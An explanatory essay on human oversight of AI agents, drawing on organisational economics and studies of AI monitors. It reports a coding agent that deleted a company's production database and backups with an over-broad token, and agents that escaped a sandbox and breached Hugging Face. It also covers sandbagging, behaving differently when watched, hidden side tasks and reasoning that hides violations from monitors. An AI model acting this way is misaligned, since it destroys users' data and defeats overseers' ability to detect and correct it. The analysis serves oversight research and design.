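# How much authority human overseers need over the AI systems they monitor

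## What authority over an AI agent consists of

Human oversight of an AI system means assigning people to watch it, notice when it goes wrong and intervene. Pilots, plant operators and air traffic controllers have supervised automated machinery for decades, and legislators have since included the idea in AI laws such as the EU AI Act. Much of the thinking behind human oversight assumed a system that gives an answer, such as a diagnosis or a credit score, which a person then accepts or rejects. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes AI agents, by contrast, as systems that pursue goals by acting, without asking permission at each step.

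People now supervise AI agents that work faster than they do and, in some fields, better. Researchers disagree about whether such a supervisor, or *overseer*, must match the agent in ability and power, or whether a weaker person with good tools can do the job under the right conditions. The answer depends largely on the *capability gap*, meaning how much better the agent is than its overseer at the task.

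The agents in question are *semi-autonomous*, meaning that they choose and carry out many steps towards a goal, while people set the task and can in principle intervene. Intervening is awkward in practice because the agent produces a stream of small actions with no obvious moment to step in. Actions that matter little individually may add up to serious damage. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* points out that having a person review every action would defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent.

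### A junior engineer and a live database

Suppose a software company asks a coding agent to tidy up its customer records and a junior engineer to supervise it. The agent has credentials for the live database that customers' bookings run on, and it writes and runs its own commands. The engineer watches the commands scroll past and has a button that halts the agent. Her manager would say that she has authority over it.

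According to Jer Crane, founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, a coding agent deleted the company's production database and its backups on 24 April 2026, in nine seconds and with a single call to the cloud provider (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*). Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* adds that the agent was working in a staging environment (a separate copy for testing) when it ran into a problem with credentials and used an access token that was meant for a narrow function but carried broad permissions. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, notes that Crane relied heavily on the model's own explanation of what went wrong. The reports also disagree about the damage. Landymore writes that the provider restored all the data, while Techzine reports that months of it could not be fully recovered.

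In a case like this, "authority" covers at least five things, and the engineer can have some without the others.

Part of an overseer's authority is the right to decide. A company's rules may require her approval before any command touches live data, or they may reserve that approval for someone else. In March 2026, Amazon reportedly began requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted code changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which cites the Financial Times. The rule followed a run of outages. Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* reports that one of them took the shop's website and app down for nearly six hours. Under such a rule, a junior engineer may monitor the AI, but a senior colleague decides whether to accept its changes. Economists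 call a recognised right to decide formal authority and distinguish it from real authority, which is actual influence over what happens.

Authority also includes access, meaning what the overseer can see or demand, such as logs, the agent's reasoning, the permissions on its token, or a repeat run on a copy of the data. According to Crane, nobody at PocketOS knew that the token with such sweeping powers existed, so a supervisor of any rank would have struggled to ask the right question about it. Access also depends on which stage of the process a person oversees. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in one of its commands. An engineer who agrees to "clean up the staging data" has not seen which storage volume the agent will name when it does so.

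Competence to judge an agent's actions is separate from access to information about them. A novice with every log in the company can see a deletion command without being able to tell whether it is harmless or ruinous. A veteran database administrator could tell, but not without access to the logs.

An overseer's practical power to stop an agent depends on technical controls and timing. Techzine reports that the cloud provider's interface did not require confirmation before the deletion, and that the safety rules existed only as instructions in prompts and configuration, which nothing enforced. An engineer watching the agent would have had at most nine seconds to notice, understand and act, and halting the agent after it had sent the deletion call would not have helped.

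The last component is standing, which consists of the overseer's rank, independence and protection from penalty when she objects. Suppose she halts the agent on the day of a product launch over a command that turns out to be harmless. If her manager holds the delay against her, she may well hesitate the next time, even if every other component is in place.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) draws a similar list from agent design. Its requirements for overseeing a running agent are an authority boundary, a checkpoint that depends on the risk, an independent basis for judgment, and a stopping effect. The checkpoint is a useful addition because a deletion needs an interruption, while a step that only reads data may not. Standing is missing from this list, and it is missing or nearly missing from more elaborate ones.

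### Oversight and control

Whether the engineer is exercising "oversight" depends on how the term is defined. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) criticizes writers on AI for using oversight and control interchangeably, and proposes a distinction. Control is operational, acts before or during the system's work, and tries to prevent failures. Oversight either belongs to policy and governance or comes after the fact, and it mostly detects failures, repairs them or gives people reasons to avoid the next one. For example, giving an agent an access token that cannot delete live data is control, while reviewing last week's logs is oversight.

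An engineer monitoring an agent live does not fit neatly under either oversight or control. Manheim and Homewood classify live monitoring as "active oversight", although it happens during the action, and they concede that any oversight meant to prevent harm needs control. They also give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector, which can be described as a machine plus an overseer or as a single system with a control component inside it. They leave that choice to management. The distinction is therefore less sharp than the definitions suggest, but spotting a bad command still does not prevent harm unless some mechanism can block it.

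They are sceptical about this kind of case, arguing that real-time oversight of code changes by language models is not meaningful because even active developers of a complex system often do not understand what a change will do. Overseers must instead rely on tests and formal guarantees. They offer no measurements to support this, and the argument seems more persuasive for a sprawling change to a program than for one command that deletes a table. But retrospective oversight alone is also insufficient for irreversible actions where the remaining risk is unacceptable, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), which lists changes to production databases among such actions.

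Most writers in the field use "oversight" to include stopping the system as well as watching it. "Control" is then a good name for the means by which overseers put their judgment into effect, such as permissions, confirmation steps and stop buttons.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024), written by computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers, takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. It argues that an overseer is effective, meaning that she can reliably reduce risk, if and only if she meets four conditions.

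An overseer has *causal power* if she can establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world. In the database case, she can block the command or undo its effects. A broken stop button does not count, and neither does an objection that everyone ignores by default. The paper calls these pseudo-options.

*Epistemic access* is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the situation in which the overseer must decide: what the agent is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist, and what each would do.

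*Self-control* means that the overseer can decide on any of the available courses of action and follow through. Exhaustion and boredom undermine it. If watching the agent is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails even if the button works and the screen is easy to read.

An overseer has *fitting intentions* if she wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests. An engineer who only wants to get through the queue before six o'clock lacks them.

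Sterz and colleagues treat all four conditions as matters of degree, and use "effective" to mean effective enough in the context. In their view, the first three together amount to moral responsibility, and effectiveness also requires fitting intentions. It follows that an engineer with nine seconds and no means of blocking the call is not morally responsible for the deletion, though organisations may still blame her. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites the legal scholar Fink's warning that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", held responsible for failures that she could not realistically have prevented.

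Set against the five components of authority, the conditions cover some ground well and some hardly at all.

| Component of authority | Nearest condition in Sterz and colleagues | What the condition leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Right to decide | Causal power, in part | Whether others recognise the decision as hers to make |
| Access | Epistemic access | A right to demand logs or repeat runs, as distinct from what she happens to know |
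| Competence to judge | Epistemic access and self-control | Competence has no condition of its own |
| Practical power to stop | Causal power | Little |
| Standing | None directly | Rank, independence, protection from penalty |

The paper deliberately leaves out competence as a separate condition. A competent person, roughly, knows what to do and is able to do it, and the other conditions already require that. According to the paper, an overseer without competence is unlikely to be effective, if she can be at all. This is reasonable as a definition, but it doesn't establish how large a capability gap an overseer can tolerate, because what counts as "sufficient" knowledge depends on the situation.

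The omission of standing is more serious. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, and halting the agent is a real but unattractive option for the engineer when doing so would lose her a promotion. She therefore has causal power under their definition, and the fault appears to lie in her intentions if she does not use it. They come closest to discussing standing in their remarks on accountability, where they suggest that people who must file a report after each override may let a bad output pass if they expect to have no good explanation. A company could fix that by changing how it treats people who object, without changing anything about the engineer.

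The conditions may also be less separate in people's minds than they are in theory. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These findings concern feelings of responsibility and do not show that the participants oversaw the drone any worse. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that the designers of an oversight interface could encourage good intentions by making the work motivating and satisfying, though they may not be able to stop someone with ill intent from overseeing badly.

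### Three layers of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates the task layer, where the AI system and its users work, from an oversight layer that monitors it and intervenes. The paper divides the oversight layer into three parts and shows what each may do, using AI support for reading head scans as an example.

In the real-time layer, the radiologist can ignore, override or correct a single output and escalate an urgent case. In the systemic layer, senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers look at patterns across many cases and can restrict the system's use, suspend it or order retraining. In the compliance layer, regulators, compliance officers and accreditation bodies can impose sanctions or withdraw certification. At the software company, the junior engineer would reject a command, a platform team would reduce the token's permissions,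 and a compliance officer could demand evidence that both had done their jobs.

The people who use an AI system directly sometimes, but not always, have the power to stop it entirely. In the framework's hiring example, the manager who sees individual applicants can only disregard the AI's score, while technicians and compliance officers can switch the scoring off. But front-line air traffic controllers can disable a malfunctioning system themselves, and people with diabetes can turn off an automated insulin pump. In these last two cases, harm seems able to arrive quickly, and there seems to be a manual procedure to fall back on. All of these examples are illustrations by specialists, so they show how experts would allocate powers but not how well anyone uses them.

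Gaube and colleagues define authority narrowly, as whether the overseer has the necessary access or permissions. An overseer's standing in the organization gets more attention in roles removed from direct operation. Gaube and colleagues' air traffic example separates compliance staff from operational roles, and Manheim and Homewood list whistle-blower protection among the requirements for after-the-fact management review. Layered oversight also carries a risk that responsibility will diffuse, which Gaube and colleagues found between two designated overseers when they filled in their hiring example.

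### Four positions on what the overseer needs

According to the *parity view*, an overseer must roughly match the system in capability or power, because someone who cannot follow what an agent is doing cannot tell when to intervene. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents' superhuman speed and scale make effective oversight difficult even when overseers have kill-switches and rollbacks.

The *weak-monitor view* is that a less capable overseer can suffice if the checking procedure is well designed. Its appeal comes from the idea that checking work is often easier than producing it. Methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, are designed to increase this advantage.

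Supporters of the *backed-authority view* accept less capable overseers but insist that they have enforceable powers and protection when they object. A correct objection has no effect if the overseer can't enforce it or is afraid to raise it.

On the *institutional view*, oversight should rest on organisations and layered checks, because individuals tire, defer to machines and take the blame for failures they cannot control. Sterz and colleagues discuss Ben Green's analysis of 41 policy documents. Green wants evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do so. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers, deployers and users should share a burden that now falls almost entirely on users.

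## Why the right to decide is not the same as control

The junior engineer in the database example may have the right to reject the agent's commands and still approve whatever it proposes, because she has no better idea of her own. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, analyse the same problem in companies. They attribute the gap between formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (control over the decision) to differences in information. A boss can reverse her subordinate's decision, but she won't if he knows much more than she does and their aims are not too far apart. The paper gives the example of top executives, who often rubber-stamp the projects that their divisions propose.

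### How the model works

The 1997 model has a *principal*, who is the boss, and an *agent*, a human subordinate who looks for a project on her behalf. Several possible projects look identical at the start, and at least one is bad enough that neither would want to choose blindly. They can also do nothing, which gives both a payoff of zero.

The principal's favourite project would earn her a profit B. The subordinate's favourite would give him a private benefit b, such as better career prospects or less work. If his favourite goes ahead, she earns αB on average, where α, the *congruence parameter*, measures how well his choice serves her. It is above 0 and at most 1. In the simplest version, α is the probability that both favour the same project, and if they favour different ones, his earns her nothing. Similarly, β measures how well her choice serves him.

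Both of them then investigate. The principal learns all the payoffs with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate learns them with probability e. Investigating costs them g_P(E) and g_A(e) in time and effort, and these costs rise ever more steeply. An informed subordinate recommends his favourite, while an uninformed one admits ignorance and recommends doing nothing. An informed principal picks her own favourite whatever he recommends. An uninformed principal approves his proposal, since αB is better than zero. Their expected payoffs are therefore:

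- Principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)
- Subordinate: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

The first term in each line covers cases where the principal is informed, and the second covers cases where only the subordinate is. The last term is the cost of becoming informed.

Suppose an overseer has the formal right to decide every case but manages to inform herself about only one in ten (E = 0.1), while the AI agent is informed about nine in ten (e = 0.9). The overseer determines 10% of decisions and the agent determines 81% (0.9 × 0.9). In the remaining 9%, neither is informed.

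Taking away her right to decide would change little here. If the agent had the final word, the outcome would differ only when both were informed and favoured different projects, and both are informed in 9% of cases. With B = 1, α = 0.8, and E and e held fixed, her right to overrule is worth 0.09 × 0.2, or 0.018 per decision. Her total payoff is about 0.75 before costs, and it would rise to 0.86 if she could inform herself about half of the decisions instead of a tenth.

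But a principal can hurt herself by checking too closely. The subordinate gets his way only when she is uninformed, so his return on a little more effort is (1 − E)b, where E is her chance of being informed and b is his benefit from getting his way. If she raises E from 0.1 to 0.5, that return falls from 0.9b to 0.5b, so he investigates less and she receives fewer useful proposals in the cases she has not looked into herself. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with ordinary monitoring, in which both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement, and more checking improves behaviour. Enforcing a ban on deleting live data is ordinary monitoring, while second-guessing how a colleague restructures a program is closer to their model.

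### One overseer, many agents

*Span of control* is the number of subordinates one manager directs. In the model, the principal's burden depends on the total attention she pays to all of them, so each new subordinate makes it harder for her to stay informed about the others.

Suppose the burden of giving a little more attention rises in proportion to the attention she already gives, and every agent remains informed about 90% of its decisions. Her total attention then stays the same however many agents she oversees, and she divides it among them, so E falls from 0.1 with one agent to 0.01 with ten.

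| Agents per overseer | Overseer determines | Agents determine | No informed proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| 2 | 5% | 85.5% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 1% | 89.1% | 9.9% |

Her formal authority is the same in every row. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2017) considers the possibility that human judgment gets worse as people monitor more environments, and calls the result "real machine authority". *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says it is crucial to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors.

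Urgency also shifts real authority to the subordinate. Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who starts investigating only when a proposal arrives and loses profit during the delay. The sooner the project will become obsolete, the less thoroughly she checks it, and if her interests and the subordinate's are closely enough aligned, she approves it without checking at all. An AI agent that issues a command every few seconds pushes its overseer towards approving without checking, even before fatigue from repeated approvals sets in.

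Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-organised firms overload their managers. An overloaded manager can't interfere much, which assures her subordinates that their efforts will count. This argument depends on people working harder when their boss leaves them alone. Having a busy overseer doesn't make an AI agent try harder. Without that benefit, a firm should stop adding agents sooner, when another one no longer earns enough to cover the cost of supervising it.

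### What a veto is worth to someone who cannot judge

In the basic model, an informed subordinate's proposal never costs the principal more than a missed profit, and so she always approves it when she is uninformed. An AI agent with credentials for a live database can do much worse. Consider an extension of the model in which a good proposal earns B and a bad one causes a loss L, and let *a* be the chance that the proposal is good. An uninformed overseer should approve only if

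*a*B > (1 − *a*)L

With B = 1 and L = 9, *a* must exceed 0.9. *Accept or Reject* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) studies a similar choice and derives the same threshold for a principal who can rely only on her prior beliefs.

An overseer who cannot tell good proposals from bad ones can only approve everything or reject everything. If *a* is 0.95, approving everything earns her 0.5 per proposal on average (0.95 − 0.05 × 9). If *a* is 0.85, approving everything loses 0.5 per proposal on average, so she should reject everything, which amounts to not using the agent. Her veto has some value because it lets her refuse a losing bet, but she can't use it to keep only the good proposals. An overseer who could judge each proposal would earn an average of 0.95 per proposal in the first case and 0.85 in the second.

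She can improve on this without learning to judge the agent's work if she knows how much harm a mistake would do. If L is only 0.1, as it might be for reading a file, she can approve when *a* is above about 0.09. If L is 99, *a* must exceed 0.99. A novice could reasonably approve the first kind of action and refuse the second.

A veto also lets the overseer demand evidence. Aghion and Tirole point out that, when one of the projects would cause a loss, an uninformed principal can withhold approval until the subordinate has ruled that project out. She must be able to verify what he shows her, but even a crude test may be enough. Suppose *a* is 0.85, and all good proposals pass a test that half of the bad ones fail. About 92% of the proposals that pass are good, which is above the threshold of 0.9, so an overseer who would otherwise have to reject everything can approve whatever passes.

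*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets a similar standard for approval in research. A person's approval is meaningful only if they can inspect the evidence and objections, request further checks, and actually override or escalate a recommendation. Otherwise it risks becoming a formality. The paper also warns that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI. An overseer therefore needs evidence she can check rather than more commentary from the system.

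All of this assumes that the overseer has some idea of what *a* is. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting an AI system's authority continuously as evidence about it accumulates. The evidence required grows quickly with the stakes. After 29 good proposals in a row, an overseer could be 95% confident that *a* is above 0.9, but she would need 299 in a row to be equally confident that it is above 0.99. These figures hold only if the proposals are independent and of the same kind, and if somebody recognises a bad outcome when it occurs.

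### When to leave the decision to the subordinate

If a subordinate knows more than the principal, she might do better by letting him decide. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares this with asking him for advice she cannot verify. For example, a division manager might always want a slightly larger budget than headquarters would choose. Headquarters expects him to exaggerate and trims his figure. He anticipates this and adjusts his report, so headquarters doesn't learn everything he knows. If headquarters lets him set the budget, it will be a little too large, but it will reflect everything he knows.

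Dessein concludes that the principal should delegate when the conflict of interest is small relative to her uncertainty, and that keeping a veto typically makes her worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Bouvard, Jullien and Martimort (2025) explain in *Economics of Procurement and Organizational Design* that a subordinate who expects a veto starts to distort his choices again.

This result is a problem for the backed-authority view, which holds that overseers should have enforceable powers even when they know less than the agent. But other economists have found that the result depends on the kind of decision. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, shows that a veto can work better than delegation, however far preferences diverge within the feasible range, if low-quality proposals are likely enough and the veto deters them.

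Garfagnini and colleagues study accept-or-reject decisions, where the subordinate has no figure to inflate. If his bias is small, following his advice and handing him the decision lead to the same outcome. If his bias is large and the principal would reject the project without advice, she does better to keep the decision and ignore him. They also find that a principal with some information of her own should listen to the subordinate and keep the final say. Approving or blocking a database command is a yes-or-no decision with a possible loss, so their model and Marino's seem to fit an overseer's position better than the budget example does.

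### Choosing between a person and an AI

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the Aghion-Tirole model to a firm that must give the final say to either an employee or an AI. The AI serves the firm's interests, while the employee may have different goals. For example, a lorry driver may want to go through a friend's town for lunch. E is now the probability that the AI learns the payoffs, at no extra cost to the firm.

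The employee makes more effort when he has the final say, because his return on effort is (1 − Eβ)b if he decides and (1 − E)b if the AI does. Both returns fall as the AI becomes more reliable (as E rises), so he may make less effort and "fall asleep at the wheel".

A better AI can therefore leave the firm worse off. This happens with the paper's simplest cost function when b = 1, α = 0.8 and the AI has the final say. Without a working AI, the employee makes a full effort and the firm earns 0.8B. If the AI learns the payoffs 37.5% of the time, the employee makes less effort and the firm's profit falls to about 0.69B. Profit doesn't return to 0.8B until the AI learns the payoffs 75% of the time.

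Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm should give the decision to the AI if the AI is reliable enough or the employee's aims are far enough from the firm's. If the AI is unreliable and the employee's aims are close to the firm's, the employee should decide. In some cases, the firm would keep the employee putting in effort by choosing a less reliable AI than it could build, or one biased towards choices the employee dislikes. These results are theoretical, and the paper doesn't test how strongly real employees respond.

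An overseer who backs up a capable AI agent faces a similar temptation. In the original model, the principal's return on checking is (1 − αe)B. If αe rises from 0.5 to 0.9 because the agent has improved, her return falls from 0.5B to 0.1B, so it makes sense for her to check less. A possible large loss L would give her a reason to keep checking only if she or her employer would bear it.

### Who sets the agent's options

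Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction between formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (effective control over decisions) to AI systems that advise companies. Such a system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs before managers see them, even though managers keep the right to sign off.

Park adds that the company does not fully control the system either. The vendor trains it towards certain values, the company can adjust only prompts and workflows, and the user only the questions. He calls this "stacked delegation". He gave language models 20 business dilemmas with two options each and tested whether legitimate changes in context could reverse their recommendations. He compared versions of Meta's Llama from before and after alignment training, in which developers fine-tune a model towards chosen values,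 and found the later version much less able to change its recommendation. Leading commercial models were at least comparably rigid, but he could not compare them before and after alignment training, so the evidence that it caused their rigidity is indirect.

Some of this rigidity is deliberate, since vendors want their models to resist pressure to do harm. It still means a manager with full formal authority may never see an option she would have preferred. She can reject the recommendation, but she then has to work out the alternative herself, which she bought the system to avoid doing.

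*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) traces the gap between the right to decide and actual control to the people who design and configure an agent, whose role is often overlooked. At PocketOS, whoever issued the token with broad permissions had more influence over what the agent could do to the database than anyone watching the agent that day.

### Where AI agents depart from the model

The subordinate in the 1997 model has private interests. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* replaces these with misalignment and behavioural drift. An AI agent may have acquired dispositions that diverge from what its principal wants, even though it doesn't want a promotion or an easier job. *Intelligent AI Delegation* says that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but expects this to change if agents come to act for many users and organisations. Congruence (α) can still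 measure how often the agent's choice suits the overseer. But the 1997 model treats α as a known constant, and a drifting agent's α may fall without anyone noticing.

A bigger difference is that AI systems have no significant effort costs beyond those of developing them, as Athey and colleagues note, so their effort does not fall when the overseer checks more. This mostly removes the main reason for leaving a capable subordinate alone, which is that checking discourages effort. Checking still takes the overseer's time and slows the agent down.

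The model also assumes that subordinates admit when they don't know, which language models do not do reliably. In the worked example, if an agent guessed in the 9% of cases where it had no informed proposal, its overseer would see 90 proposals in every 100 decisions, 81 informed and nine guessed. Even if every informed proposal were good, *a* would be only 0.9 if all the guesses were bad, which is the value at which she gains nothing by approving when L = 9.

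The principal in the model can always learn more by trying harder. Aghion and Tirole set aside differences in competence, although they acknowledge that these may also affect who should have authority. A large capability gap would make E harder to raise, and for some decisions no amount of effort by the overseer may be enough. The parity view is strongest for those decisions, because she would be approving or rejecting blindly.

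Finally, the principal can overrule the subordinate before anything happens. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, go further and argue that formal authority resides only at the top, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. But many AI agents act before anyone reviews their decisions. Aghion and Tirole call a variant like this contingent delegation: the subordinate starts without approval, and the principal can stop the work later at a cost, which she does only when the benefit exceeds that cost. This describes an engineer watching an agent run, as long as she can still undo what it has done. If the agent has deleted the only copy of the data, she can no longer overrule it, so letting it act first has let it make the final decision.

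## What the overseer is able to see

An overseer with enough time and skill to check an agent's work can still be unable to tell good work from bad, because the record she sees looks the same either way. Suppose a software company serves many customers from one system, and a customer asks the company's AI assistant which delivery address is on file for them. If the assistant replies with another customer's address, the transcript may read exactly as it would if the answer were right, and an expert reading it would be no more likely than a novice to notice the error.

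*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) argues that several failures important to AI safety consist of a difference between what the system did and what it would have done if one thing had changed. A record of a single run doesn't contain that difference. These failures include leaks between customers, *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly at a task) and behaving differently when watched.

### A limit on what one record can reveal

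Xu's argument uses *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of bad runs a monitor blocks and the share of good runs it approves. A monitor that blocks everything scores 50%, as does one that guesses at random.

*Total variation distance* (TV) measures how much the records of good runs differ from those of bad runs. For any set of possible records, a good run and a bad run each have some probability of producing a record in that set. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all sets. It is 0 if each record has the same probability in good and bad runs, and 1 if good and bad runs never produce the same record.

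For any monitor that reads one record,

balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

To prove the limit, let A be the set of records that the monitor approves, and let P₀(A) and P₁(A) be the probabilities that a good run and a bad run produce a record in A. The monitor approves a share P₀(A) of good runs and blocks a share 1 − P₁(A) of bad ones. The average of these shares is 1/2 + [P₀(A) − P₁(A)]/2, and the difference P₀(A) − P₁(A) can't exceed TV. A monitor reaches the limit by approving the records that good runs produce more often than bad runs do. Xu presents the inequality as a classical result and applies it to AI oversight.

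If TV is 0.2, the limit is 60%. Suppose a warning appears in the logs of 30% of bad runs and 10% of good ones, and the logs are otherwise alike. A monitor that blocks every run with a warning stops 30% of the bad runs and approves 90% of the good ones, so its average accuracy across the two groups is 60%. No monitor can get a higher average from those logs, however intelligent it is. If only one run in 100 is bad, about 97% of the runs this monitor blocks will be good.

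Limited access matters less when the record plainly shows the failure. A command to delete a live database is visible in a single log, so an overseer who misses it probably lacks knowledge or time. Xu's analysis divides a monitor's errors into those caused by information missing from the record, by missing background knowledge, and by failure to use what the monitor has. A more capable overseer can reduce the last two kinds of error, but only more access can supply the missing information.

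### What nine models did with the evidence

Xu tested this with 40 kinds of personal information, each with four plausible values. In the hardest version, a program picked two values and assigned one to the customer by coin toss, so clean and leaking runs produced the same records equally often and TV was exactly 0. In easier versions, the leaked value sometimes came from the wrong kind of field, such as the blood type "O+" given as a delivery address. When the leaked value always came from the wrong kind of field, TV was 1.

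Nine language models acted as monitors, ranging from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. At a TV of 0, they all scored about 50%, which is the best possible result. At a TV of 1, a 20-line program that checked whether the value belonged in the field scored 100%, while the models averaged 60.9% and the best scored 70%. More capable models did not clearly do better, although nine models are too few to rule out a moderate effect of capability.

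Xu then added an instruction to check whether the value was the right kind for the field. The average for the seven models that received it rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, so most of their shortfall came from not knowing what to look for. Xu does not explain the remaining 16 points, though capability may account for some of them.

For the hardest version, Xu gave the monitors more evidence. A second run repeated the customer's request but changed the other customer's data, so a different answer indicated a leak. Xu also gave some monitors a rule to compare the two values and block the reply if they differed.

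| What the monitor received | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| One record | 50.5% |
| One record and the rule, with an instruction to imagine a second run | 50.4% |
| A real second run | 65.8% |
| A real second run and the rule | 90.0% |
| The customer's true stored value (six models) | 68.2% |
| The customer's true stored value and the rule (six models) | 100% |

Imagining the second run didn't help because the models usually restated the value they had already seen. Their imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time.

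These results come from a single-author preprint that mostly tests one kind of failure, on models well behind the current ones. Adding one instruction changed the scores so much that other wordings might change them too. Xu also discloses that two language-model judges missed a bias in an earlier version of the test, and that fixing it overturned three findings. The mathematical limit does not depend on these test results.

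Providing a second run and the rule does not help every monitor. In a second experiment, on models that agree with whatever the user believes, monitors with one record again scored about 50%. With a second run and the rule they averaged 83.9%, but individual monitors ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o-mini, which was very good at spotting leaks, did no better than chance here. Xu did not test sandbagging or behaviour under observation, so applying the results to those failures is still an analogy.

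### The right to demand a second run

When TV is 0, a more capable monitor doesn't help, but adding a second run and a comparison rule gained about 40 points in Xu's test. The right to demand a second run can therefore help an overseer more than a better monitor would. This also counts against the parity view, because an overseer as capable as the agent would still have to guess if she had only one record.

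To use the right, the junior engineer would need the agent's original inputs, a copy of the database on which she could safely rerun the agent, permission to change one condition, and a budget for the computation. Her company has to arrange most of these before anything goes wrong.

The overseer would also need to know which parts of the replies to compare. AI systems rarely word a reply the same way twice, so blocking every run that differs from its repeat would block nearly everything. Xu's monitors did well when they compared only the requested value, scoring 88.4% with two runs and 99.3% with four. But this method caught only 1.4% of leaks that appeared elsewhere in the reply. Comparing the whole reply caught 90.4% of those leaks but wrongly flagged 75.7% of clean replies.

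Small differences in behaviour take many reruns to detect, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. If a changed condition alters the agent's behaviour in 5% of cases, the overseer needs hundreds of reruns. A system that recognises a rerun as a test may also behave well only during the test.

Storing logs takes fewer resources than rerunning an AI system, and overseers can return to the logs with better tools. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a *sandbox*, an isolated testing environment, and later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape,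 more than 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran this test, so the result is weaker evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar incident.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act, which gives an overseer a longer record. Adding this text can't reduce TV, and so can't lower the limit on what an ideal monitor could achieve, because a monitor could always ignore it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) adds that the reasoning can help only if it carries information about the model's output beyond what the prompt gives. The paper also distinguishes ideal monitors from real ones, which may fail to extract that information.

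In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitors that read a model's reasoning did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors limited to its actions and outputs. The paper used 13 evaluations across 24 environments. One model performed a task, and another judged something about how it had done so, such as whether it had relied on a hint or cheated on a coding problem. Results were generally good, but scores on one test of sycophancy were very low.

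Other researchers have found similar benefits in openly available models. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a monitor that read only the final answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which a model's reasoning acknowledged the influence of a misleading hint. In another 11.8% of influenced cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied two small models that process information in repeated loops, and also reports much lower scores for monitors that saw only actions.

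How much an overseer learns from a model's reasoning, beyond what its actions show, depends on the type of failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) observes that highly destructive actions are often incriminating enough on their own. But if a model does poor safety research, its actions alone may not reveal whether it was sandbagging or not good enough. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that reasoning helped when an agent stated a hidden side task in its reasoning but left no evidence of it in its tool use. The paper still relies mainly on actions, because reasoning may be unavailable or may not reflect what drove the agent's behaviour.

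Access also affects how much a monitor gains from thinking longer. When OpenAI gave monitors more computation to judge its o4-mini model, their performance improved faster if they could read the model's reasoning. This supports the weak-monitor view, but OpenAI also found that more capable monitors generally did better, so capability still matters.

An overseer can also ask for more reasoning afterward. OpenAI asked its models follow-up questions, such as whether they had meaningfully used a hint. In results OpenAI calls preliminary, monitors got more information when they could read the reasoning behind the reply than when they saw only the reply. The right to question an agent is therefore less useful without the right to read its reasoning.

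Extra text sometimes makes a real monitor worse, though. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as the monitor, missed 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation, and 51% when it also received the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or a reason for the decline. The reasoning may have made violations look justified, and AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. Organisations should therefore test their monitors with and without the reasoning before assuming that more access will help.

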